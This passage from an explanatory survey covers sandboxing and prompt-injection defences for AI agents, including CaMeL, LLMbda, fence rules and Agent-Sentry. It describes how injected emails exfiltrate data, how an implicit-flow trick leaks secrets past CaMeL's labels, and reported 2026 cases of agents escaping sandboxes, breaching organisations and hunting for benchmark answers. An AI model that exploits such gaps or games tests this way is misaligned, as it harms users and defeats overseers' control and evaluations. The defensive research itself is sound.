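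Lampson's rule would let a confined program call only other confined programs or ones the customer trusts. A public website isn't confined, and users may trust it to deliver software packages without considering what else it does. Anthropic warns that approving a domain as broad as github.com, where anyone can publish files, may let data leak out. Claude Code's standard proxy checks only the destination's name and can't read encrypted traffic.

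Varda and Pai argue that specific functions are a better way to limit a program than network filters, because both the agent and its supervisor can tell exactly what is allowed. This works well for services that Alice uses every day, but it is harder for a coding agent, which may need documentation or packages from sites nobody listed in advance. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes a compromise the company uses for its own staff, which allows expected destinations, blocks some others, and requests approval before the agent contacts an unfamiliar one.

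### A list of every six-character string

A program with no access to the network or to secrets can still use up its computer's memory or processor time. In *Improving LLM Agents with Reinforcement Learning on Cryptographic CTF Challenges*, Muzsai, Imolai and Lukács (2025) trained a small model to solve code-breaking puzzles. Up to four times per puzzle, the model could write a Python program, which a server ran in a container. It earned a reward of 1 for the right answer and smaller rewards along the way, including 0.5 if its program ran without an error.

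During training, the agent wrote a program to put every possible six-character string in a list. ASCII, the basic character set for English text, has 95 printable characters, so the list would have had 95<sup>6</sup> entries, or about 735 billion. At one byte per character, the text alone would have filled 4.4 terabytes. The server didn't check how much memory the program would need before running it, and the container ran out of memory and crashed.

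Trying every possibility is a normal way to break a weak code, and no attacker or prompt injection was involved. The program would also have finished eventually on a large enough computer, so even a language that rules out endless loops would have allowed it. Muzsai and colleagues recommend limits on time and memory, which would have stopped the program after a small part of the list. In a related experiment, they found that hints led smaller models to write wasteful programs of this kind, while more capable models used the hints to write efficient ones. More capable models may therefore need these limits less often, but an operator can't know in advance which programs will need them.

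An agent's meter also has to cover actions outside the sandbox. A loop that sends 10,000 emails uses little memory or processor time, so Alice needs a limit on messages as well.

### Expressions in n8n

Muzsai's server was meant to run programs, but a feature that looks much more limited can end up running them too. One example is the expressions feature in n8n, a popular tool for automating office work. Users link steps into a workflow, such as receiving an email, asking a language model to summarise it and saving the summary. Between the steps they can write short expressions, for example to insert a customer's name into a reply.

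n8n runs the expressions that users enter in workflow fields as JavaScript, and it relied on checks inside its own process to keep that code from reaching the rest of the system. In December 2025, n8n's maintainers disclosed that a user with permission to edit workflows could write an expression that escaped these checks and ran commands on the server. They rated the flaw's severity 9.9 out of 10 and released a fix. In early 2026, researchers found more ways for expressions to escape, including one that bypassed the fix.

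The flaw was serious because n8n stores the keys to the services it connects, which may include a company's mail, databases and language models. Someone authorized to edit only one workflow could take control of all of those services. An attacker first needed an account, which usually kept strangers out but did not protect against a dishonest employee or a stolen password.

The sandboxes pysandbox and vm2 had also been repaired repeatedly. A language that could only look up named values would have avoided this problem, but n8n's users also want to reformat dates and add up orders. If they need JavaScript for that, running the expressions in a separate process without access to the keys would be safer.

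### Sandbox failures in 2026

Agents got out of their enclosures, or reached systems they shouldn't have, in several cases during 2026:

- In July, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, according to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and an independent investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems.
- Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).
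- In a benchmark by the University of Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute, agents escaped from containers through known misconfigurations or published flaws but failed at the harder cases, as Help Net Security's *Breaking out* reports.

One reading is that these were ordinary configuration mistakes. The benchmark supports this, since the agents found no new flaws and one of the weaknesses they used was access to Docker's control connection, a well-known danger. Anthropic also found that gVisor, system-call filters and virtual machines had held up in its products, while the parts its engineers had built themselves, such as Cowork's proxy, had failed. If so, operators mostly need to apply old advice more carefully.

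The other reading is that an agent is a new kind of program to contain, because it may try to escape without any attacker telling it to. Anthropic says its models have escaped a sandbox to complete a task, searched a project's history for the answers to a coding test, and recognised a benchmark and decrypted its answers. METR concluded that the attack on Hugging Face seemed mainly aimed at finding out how the test was scored. An agent that can't open a file may try another way to reach it, instead of reporting an error and stopping as a conventional program does. More capable models can find more of these workarounds.

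There is good evidence for both explanations, and they are compatible. Misconfigurations explain how the agents got out in at least some of these cases, and the agents' search for alternatives explains why an old misconfiguration mattered when it did. An exposed control connection might do no harm for years alongside a program that only resizes photographs, but an agent whose task is blocked could find and use it within minutes.

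How often this happens is much less clear. The companies report striking cases without saying how many runs ended normally, and most of what outsiders know about the sandboxes comes from the firms that sell them. Willison (2026), in *How we contain Claude across products*, praises Anthropic's account partly because such products rarely have thorough documentation. The agents in the benchmark were told to escape, so it measures ability rather than inclination. They also did better when they could use more tokens, so an agent that failed under one token budget might succeed under a larger one.

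The second reading mainly changes what an operator tests. Before relying on a sandbox, the operator can put a capable agent inside a disposable copy, with fake secrets and no route to real systems, and instruct the agent to get out. Checking that the sandbox blocks the commands a non-malicious program would use isn't enough.

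## Restricting an agent's plan, data and tools, 2023–2026

A sandbox limits what an agent's programs can reach, but it can't stop the agent from misusing a service that it needs for its work. Alice's mailbox agent has to read letters from strangers and send mail. Nobody has found a reliable way to make a language model ignore every hostile instruction in those letters. Some researchers and companies therefore assume that the model will sometimes obey one, and try to limit what the agent can do as a result.

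### Rules about dangerous combinations

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, lists three features that are dangerous together: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside world. An attacker can place instructions in content that an agent with all three will read, and so get it to look up private data and send it out. Removing any one of the features prevents this kind of theft.

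Users can assemble the combination without noticing. In Willison's example, a single MCP server for GitHub supplied all three features: it could read reports that anyone may file on a public project, read the user's private projects, and publish proposed changes where an attacker could see them. Companies have usually fixed such flaws in their own products by blocking the route by which data could leave. They can't do this for users who connect tools from several suppliers, so Willison advises those users to avoid the combination.

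Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the idea into a rule for developers. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties: it processes untrusted input, it has access to private data or sensitive systems, and it can change things or communicate externally. The last property is broader than Willison's, so the rule also covers attackers who want to delete files or make payments. Meta applies the rule to a mail agent, which could give up any one of the three:

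| What the agent gives up | How it would work | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted input | It reads only mail from trusted senders, such as close friends | An attacker takes over a friend's account |
| Private data | It runs without access to real mail, for example in a test environment | An attacker misuses whatever the agent can still change |
| Free communication | It sends mail only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft | The person approves the draft without reading it |

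An agent that needs all three properties in one session shouldn't run without supervision, such as human approval. It may also switch from one pair of properties to another. For example, it could search the web without access to private data, then permanently lose the ability to communicate before it opens the company's internal systems. A two-state monitor can enforce this, like the one for Schneider's rule against sending after reading.

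Both rules are easy to apply, because a developer can list an agent's tools without studying the model, but they are coarse. Alice's agent needs all three properties to do its job, so Meta's rule leaves her little choice except to approve each message. Meta acknowledges that some useful agents, such as those that work in the background, don't fit the rule well, and that the rule doesn't prevent lesser harms such as a false answer.

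### Keeping the planner away from the data

In April 2023, Willison had proposed a finer division, which he called the dual-LLM pattern. A privileged model takes the user's requests and can use tools, but never receives untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. If Alice asks for a summary of a letter, the quarantined model writes the summary, and ordinary software stores it under a name such as "email-summary-1". The privileged model can then use that name to have the software display the summary, without reading the summary itself.

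The pattern stops a letter from adding steps to the plan, but the letter can still corrupt the data that a legitimate step uses. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, describes an example from researchers at Google DeepMind. A user asks an assistant to send Bob a document and says that Bob's address is in the notes from their last meeting. The privileged model correctly plans to find the address and send the document to it. But the quarantined model has to read the notes, and an instruction hidden in them can make it return the attacker's address instead.

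Beurer-Kellner and colleagues collected several such designs in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025). In one, the agent fixes its plan before it reads any untrusted content. In another, the model writes its plan in a special language that lets software track untrusted data through every step.

A third approach removes text from the model's context once the model no longer needs it. Willison repeats an example in which a customer asks a chatbot for the price of a car and adds an instruction to offer a large discount. The application turns the request into a database query, then deletes the customer's words before the model writes the reply. This prevents the instruction from affecting the reply directly, but the customer's words may still have affected the query, so the application also has to restrict what the query can do.

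### CaMeL step by step

CaMeL, the Google DeepMind system from 2025, combines the two models with labels on data. Its name stands for "capabilities for machine learning", but its capabilities are tags that describe data, unlike the unforgeable tokens that Dennis and Van Horn introduced. Willison shows how it would handle a request to find Bob's address in the user's last email and send him a reminder about a meeting:

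1. The privileged model reads only the user's request. It writes a short program that fetches the email, finds the address and sends the reminder.
2. CaMeL's interpreter parses the program and runs it piece by piece.
3. When the email arrives, the interpreter tags it with its source and with who may read it.
4. The quarantined model reads the email and returns the address, which must have the form of an email address.
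5. Because the address came from the email, the interpreter gives it the same tags.
6. Before sending the reminder, the interpreter checks the policy for that tool. If the user trusts the address, the reminder goes out. Otherwise the interpreter can ask the user to approve it.

If a hostile email supplies the attacker's address, the plan stays the same and the check in step 6 catches the address. The check doesn't depend on either model detecting the attack.

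The program is written in a restricted form of Python, which CaMeL's designers chose because language models write Python well. The interpreter goes through the program's syntax tree and runs its own code for each kind of expression, so any Python feature its developers left out doesn't run, and the program can reach the outside world only through tools that the interpreter supplies as functions.

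The division also improves privacy, because the company that hosts the privileged model sees the user's request but not the email. Extracting an address is easier than planning, so the quarantined model can be smaller and might run on the user's own computer.

### What the policies cost on AgentDojo

Researchers often test such systems on AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark that gives an agent simulated tools and everyday tasks. It hides attacks in the data the tools return, and records separately whether the agent completes its task and whether the attack succeeds. The banking part has 16 tasks, such as summarising recent transactions or paying a bill described in a file. Each task is paired with nine attacks, making 144 combinations.

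Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, ran CaMeL on the banking tasks with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, three times per task and without attacks. CaMeL completed 66.7% of the runs with its policies off and 37.5% with them on. With MiMo-v2.5, it completed 70.8% with the policies off and 37.5% with them on.

These results come from the developers of a competing system, and with only 16 tasks, the margins of error are around 25 percentage points. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, cite a much better figure, 67%, for all of AgentDojo with CaMeL's default policy. Garby and colleagues report that another research system, TypeGuard, also lost performance when its developers turned on similar policies, going from 15 to 8 of 21 tasks in AgentDojo's workplace-chat suite.

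Even with the policies off, nearly all the attacks on CaMeL failed, because the attacker's text arrived after the plan was complete. One attack succeeded when the task was to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The privileged model couldn't see the file while planning, so it wrote an interpreter, a loop that ran the attacker's file as a program by reading each instruction and calling the matching tool.

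### A language designed for plans

Tallam and Miller, who work for a security company, propose replacing CaMeL's Python with a more restricted language. They argue that it's hard to predict where data will go in a Python program because variables can change type, errors can divert the program, and programs can examine and alter themselves. Their language would allow only bounded loops, simple conditions and direct function calls. It would also make security labels part of its types, so a compiler could reject an unsafe plan before it runs. They also want a machine-checked proof that the interpreter enforces its rules, but they don't present a working language or a proof.

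Bounded loops alone wouldn't make such a language safe. Tallam and Miller describe a program that reads a secret number and visits a harmless web page that many times. If the secret is 37, the page's owner counts 37 visits. The loop always finishes, and no single visit contains the secret. They suggest refusing or capping loops whose length depends on confidential data, or combining the visits into one.

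### What a branch not taken can reveal

A choice between two steps can leak a secret in the same way. Suppose an attacker wants to know whether a customer's balance is above £10,000. CaMeL blocks a program that tests the balance and then sends an email, because the decision to send depends on a secret. But Garby and colleagues describe a way round the check that researchers have known since the 1970s. The program uses two variables, *a* and *b*, which both start as true and public:

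| Step | If the balance is above £10,000 | If it isn't |
|---|---|---|
| If the balance is above £10,000, set *a* to false | *a* becomes false and secret | *a* stays true and public |
| If *a* is true, set *b* to false | Nothing happens, so *b* stays true and public | *b* becomes false and public |
| If *b* is true, send an email | The email goes out | No email goes out |

At the last step, the interpreter checks only *b*, which is labelled public, so it allows the email. The email's arrival reveals that the balance is above £10,000. The error is in the second step of the left-hand column, where *b* stays true because of a secret. CaMeL adds a label only when a step changes a variable, and this step changes nothing.

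A second flaw could make such leaks worse. CaMeL's interpreter runs inside an ordinary Python loop that retries after a failure, and the labels don't cover that loop. Whether a policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so repeated attempts could reveal the whole secret one bit at a time, as Garby and colleagues point out. For a balance below £1 million, 20 yes-or-no answers would be enough to reveal the amount.

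An attacker who controls only an email would have trouble using either flaw, because the privileged model writes the program before anyone reads the email. But a hostile or careless user request might produce a program that triggers one of them. Labels that miss some flows also can't support a general guarantee.

### LLMbda and noninterference

Garby and colleagues built LLMbda, a small programming language for agents that does have such a guarantee. It is based on the lambda calculus, the system of functions that Alonzo Church devised in the 1930s, and adds operations that send text to a model, receive a reply, and copy or clear a conversation. A program can also run code that the model writes. Developers can use these operations to build the dual-LLM pattern or a different design.

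Every value has a label, which can mark it as untrusted, secret, both or neither. A value that depends on several others gets all their labels. If a program branches on a secret, the interpreter also treats everything inside the branch as secret.

The interpreter closes the leak through *a* and *b* by blocking changes to anything public inside a secret branch. In one example, a program tells the model to remember that *x* is false. It then tests a secret and, if the secret is true, tells the model that *x* is true. The interpreter stops the run at that second message. Relabelling the conversation as secret at that point would not prevent the leak, because the conversation would stay public in a run where the secret was false.

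The resulting guarantee is a form of noninterference. If two runs start with the same public data but different bank balances, and both finish, someone who sees only the public results learns nothing about the balances. The same theorem covers untrusted data, so changing a stranger's email can't affect any result that still counts as trusted.

Two complications make this harder to state precisely. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the theorem has to compare the probabilities of results. And the interpreter sometimes stops a run because of a secret, which can itself reveal something. Garby and colleagues measure how far apart the public results of two runs are by adding up the differences in the probability of each result and halving the total. They prove that this distance is at most

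(*d*<sub>1</sub> + *d*<sub>2</sub>) / 2

where *d*<sub>1</sub> and *d*<sub>2</sub> are the probabilities that the two runs don't finish. If one balance makes the run stop 10% of the time and the other never does, the distance is at most 0.05, so the probability of any one public result can differ by at most 10 percentage points. If both runs always finish, there is no difference.

LLMbda is Turing-complete, so no checker could decide in advance whether an arbitrary program leaks. The interpreter instead updates the labels as the program runs, which means it also stops some harmless programs. Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, has verified the theorems for the interpreter that actually calls the model. Each tool's developer still has to label its data correctly and have the tool check the labels before doing anything sensitive.

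### Two successes in 1,296 attacks

Under strict noninterference, Alice's agent couldn't use anything from a letter in a trusted action. LLMbda therefore lets a program endorse a value, which means relabelling it as trusted. For example, a quarantined model might sort an email into one of eight categories. The program could then endorse the category and use it as the subject of a reply. An attacker could choose among the eight subjects but couldn't write a new one. Garby and colleagues prove that endorsement can't leak secrets, however a program uses it.

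They tested the approach with an agent called Randori. It first runs its plan on invented data and corrects any errors, then runs the finished plan on the real tools. This avoids CaMeL's unprotected retry loop, because nothing from the outside world can affect the corrections.

The researchers ran all 144 banking combinations three times with each of three models, or 1,296 runs in total. Two attacks succeeded, both with GPT-5.2. The table compares Randori with CaMeL on the two models that they used for both:

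| | Tasks completed without attacks, GPT-5.2 | Tasks completed without attacks, MiMo-v2.5 | Successful attacks in completed runs, both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, policies off | 66.7% | 70.8% | 5 of 622 |
| CaMeL, policies on | 37.5% | 37.5% | 0 of 588 |
| Randori | 75% | 64.6% | 2 of 864 |
| Randori without endorsement | Not reported | 54.2% | 0 of 432 |

The total of 1,296 runs overstates the evidence for the labels. In 97 of the 144 combinations, the attack needed a tool that the plan would never call, so fixing the plan in advance was enough to defeat it. The labels mattered only in the other 47, or 423 runs. Attacks succeeded in two of those, which is still a very low rate. But the test used the benchmark's standard attacks, not ones designed specifically to defeat Randori.

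Both successes came from the same combination of user task and attack. The user told the agent to pay a bill described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. The plan endorsed the file's contents, whatever they were. Without endorsement, the agent would have refused both the attacker's request and the genuine bill. Labels record that the payment details came from a file, but not whether those details are genuine. Garby and colleagues note that CaMeL's designers had encountered the same case and excluded it from the attacks their system was meant to stop.

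### Security compared with an agent that never obeys

Noninterference is also too strict when an agent is supposed to reveal something. Suppose Alice wants her assistant to send her free times to anyone who requests a meeting. Her calendar is private and the reply depends on it, so noninterference forbids the reply.

PlanTERS, the framework in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026), compares the real agent with an imaginary one that has the same plan and monitor but never obeys untrusted content. The real agent is relatively secure if an attacker can't use it to distinguish any secrets that they couldn't distinguish using the imaginary one. The idea comes from research on Spectre, which compared a real processor with one that doesn't run instructions early.

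Under this definition, an email that tricks the assistant into sending Alice's free times does no additional harm, because the attacker could have obtained them by requesting a meeting. An email that makes the assistant add a password-reset code breaks the rule, because no honest request would produce the code. The task determines what the agent may reveal, so nobody has to write a list.

Dongol points out a weakness in the definition. Suppose the task lets a stranger guess a secret number and answers "right" or "wrong". The stranger could distinguish any two numbers by guessing one of them, so an injection that reveals the whole number counts as relatively secure. For a four-digit code, the planned task would normally rule out only one of 10,000 possibilities, while the injection would reveal the code at once. Dongol also gives a stricter definition that rejects this case.

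### Where to put the fence

Dongol first considers an agent that looks up Alice's account number, reads an email and shows her a summary. It can also fetch web pages, although this task doesn't need any. A hostile email contains an instruction to fetch a page from the attacker's site, with the account number in the page's address. If the model follows the instruction, the attacker can find the number in the site's records. To prevent this, the monitor can withdraw the web tool when the agent reads the email. The model may still try to fetch the page, but the monitor blocks the request.

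Dongol calls such a withdrawal a fence. To show why its timing matters, he uses a similar agent that can send messages and whose plan includes a step that gives up this ability:

| Fence | Order of steps | What an injected message could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Early | Give up sending, then read the email and the secret | Nothing |
| Middle | Read the email, give up sending, then read the secret | Private data already in memory, for example from an earlier session |
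| Late | Read the email, read the secret, then give up sending | The secret, and anything already in memory |

With the middle or late fence, the model could follow instructions in the email while it can still send messages. The middle fence looks safe if one considers only the secret the agent is about to read.

The fence theorem proves that a fence at the first untrusted read protects every plan, whatever the email says, under certain conditions:

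- The monitor withdraws every tool that an injected instruction could call, and never gives one back.
- Each injected instruction makes a single tool call.
- The moments at which the model obeys follow a schedule that doesn't depend on the secrets or on the monitor's answers.
- The attacker sees the contents and order of the agent's messages, but not their timing or any refused calls.
- The run is finite. For endless runs, the theorem also requires that the model can't go on obeying injected instructions forever.

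A real model may not meet the condition about the schedule, because an email can contain the instruction "if the balance is above £10,000, do this". An attacker seems to have little to gain once the monitor has withdrawn every useful tool, but the proof doesn't cover this case. The proof also compares only runs that send the same number of messages between reads, so an attacker who can learn something from that number needs separate treatment.

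The theorem excludes agents whose model chooses each call as it goes along, which include most coding agents, because they have no fixed plan to compare their behavior with. The theorem also excludes attacks that do damage without revealing anything, such as deleting files, and tools whose replies depend on the request, such as a search engine that the attacker runs.

A fence also can't help an agent that has to reply to the email it has just read. Dongol warns that relative security doesn't detect this loss, because the imaginary agent loses the same tool. By this standard, a monitor that refuses everything is perfectly secure, so developers have to test separately whether the agent can still do its job. An agent that handles one email after another can get its tools back each time it clears its context for the next email. If it gets them back while the old email is still in the context,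 an instruction in it can take effect.

### FIDES, Progent and Agent-Sentry

Other systems control similar agents but get their rules from different sources. FIDES, from 2025, labels content by trust and secrecy and checks the labels before each tool call. Garby and colleagues report that its designers proved a noninterference theorem for one agent loop, whereas LLMbda's theorem applies to any program in the language. FIDES is designed to ignore secrets that affect only which branch a program takes, so it doesn't protect against the trick with *a* and *b*.

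Like Cedar, Progent uses a policy language. Its policies specify which tools an agent may call and with what inputs. A policy might let an agent send money only to listed accounts. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Iqbal and colleagues, 2026) objects that somebody has to write such a policy for each agent. Progent's designers suggest having a language model draft it, but a person still has to correct the draft.

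Agent-Sentry, which Sequeira and colleagues developed, learns its limits from records of an agent's past legitimate runs. It makes up to three checks before an action:

1. A classifier compares the sequence of tool calls, and the origin of each input, with the earlier runs. Forwarding an email and then deleting it might look suspicious, for example.
2. If the classifier is unsure, the system checks whether it has seen the sensitive inputs before and whether they come from a trusted source.
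3. If that doesn't settle the matter, another language model judges whether the action fits the user's request.

In its developers' tests on AgentDojo and a related benchmark, Agent-Sentry blocked 94.3% of injections that would otherwise have succeeded and allowed about 95% of legitimate runs, without anyone having to write a policy. However, it relies partly on the agent's own report of where each input came from, and its last check uses a model that may itself be misled. It suits an agent with a narrow, repetitive job better than one that often receives new kinds of request.

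### Lost tasks, policies and approvals

Agents with these defences fail some AgentDojo tasks as much because of the tasks' design as because of the defences. An agent that follows any payment instructions it finds in a file can't be safe from a forged file. TypeGuard's developers similarly concluded that many of the benchmark's tasks required sending data where no secure policy would allow it.

The loss is greater when an agent has to choose its next step based on what it has just read. Sequeira and colleagues cite a benchmark of such open-ended tasks, none of which CaMeL completed. They are also competitors, but the result is plausible because CaMeL has to plan before it sees the data. A fixed plan would suit Alice's translations much better than an investigation of why a supplier's invoices don't add up.

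People also have to write the policies and keep them up to date. Willison quotes CaMeL's designers acknowledging this burden, and says he still finds security policies difficult after two decades in the field. For Alice's translations, a list with her accountant's address may be enough. A large company may have hundreds of tools, and Tallam and Miller expect its policies to become duplicated and inconsistent unless it manages them centrally.

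Asking the user to approve actions removes the need to write some policies, but too many requests make users less attentive, as happened with Claude Code. Tallam and Miller suggest sorting actions by risk. Reading a calendar would need no approval, moving a file within the user's own folders would need a quick confirmation if untrusted data was involved, and sending money would need stronger checks. This should reduce the number of requests, but the company has to sort its tools correctly.

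An agent's security also depends on exactly what the user approves. Dongol considers an agent that asks Alice for permission to send one message. If the permission covers any message, an injected instruction can use it first to send private data, and the monitor then refuses Alice's own reply. If she approves the exact text and recipient, only that message can go out. In the rare case that the private data is identical to the approved reply, the injected call goes through and the message arrives slightly early, so an attacker who can measure when it arrives may still learn something.

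Training models to ignore injected instructions, and filtering the text they read, are much less of a burden on the user, because nobody has to write a policy or fix a plan in advance and the agent can still attempt every task. These methods become less effective when attackers adapt to them. In tests that Dongol cites, adaptive attacks got past twelve recent defences against prompt injection and related attacks. The methods are still worth adding to a system such as Randori, because a model might detect something odd about a payment request and stop a forged bill that the labels would let through.
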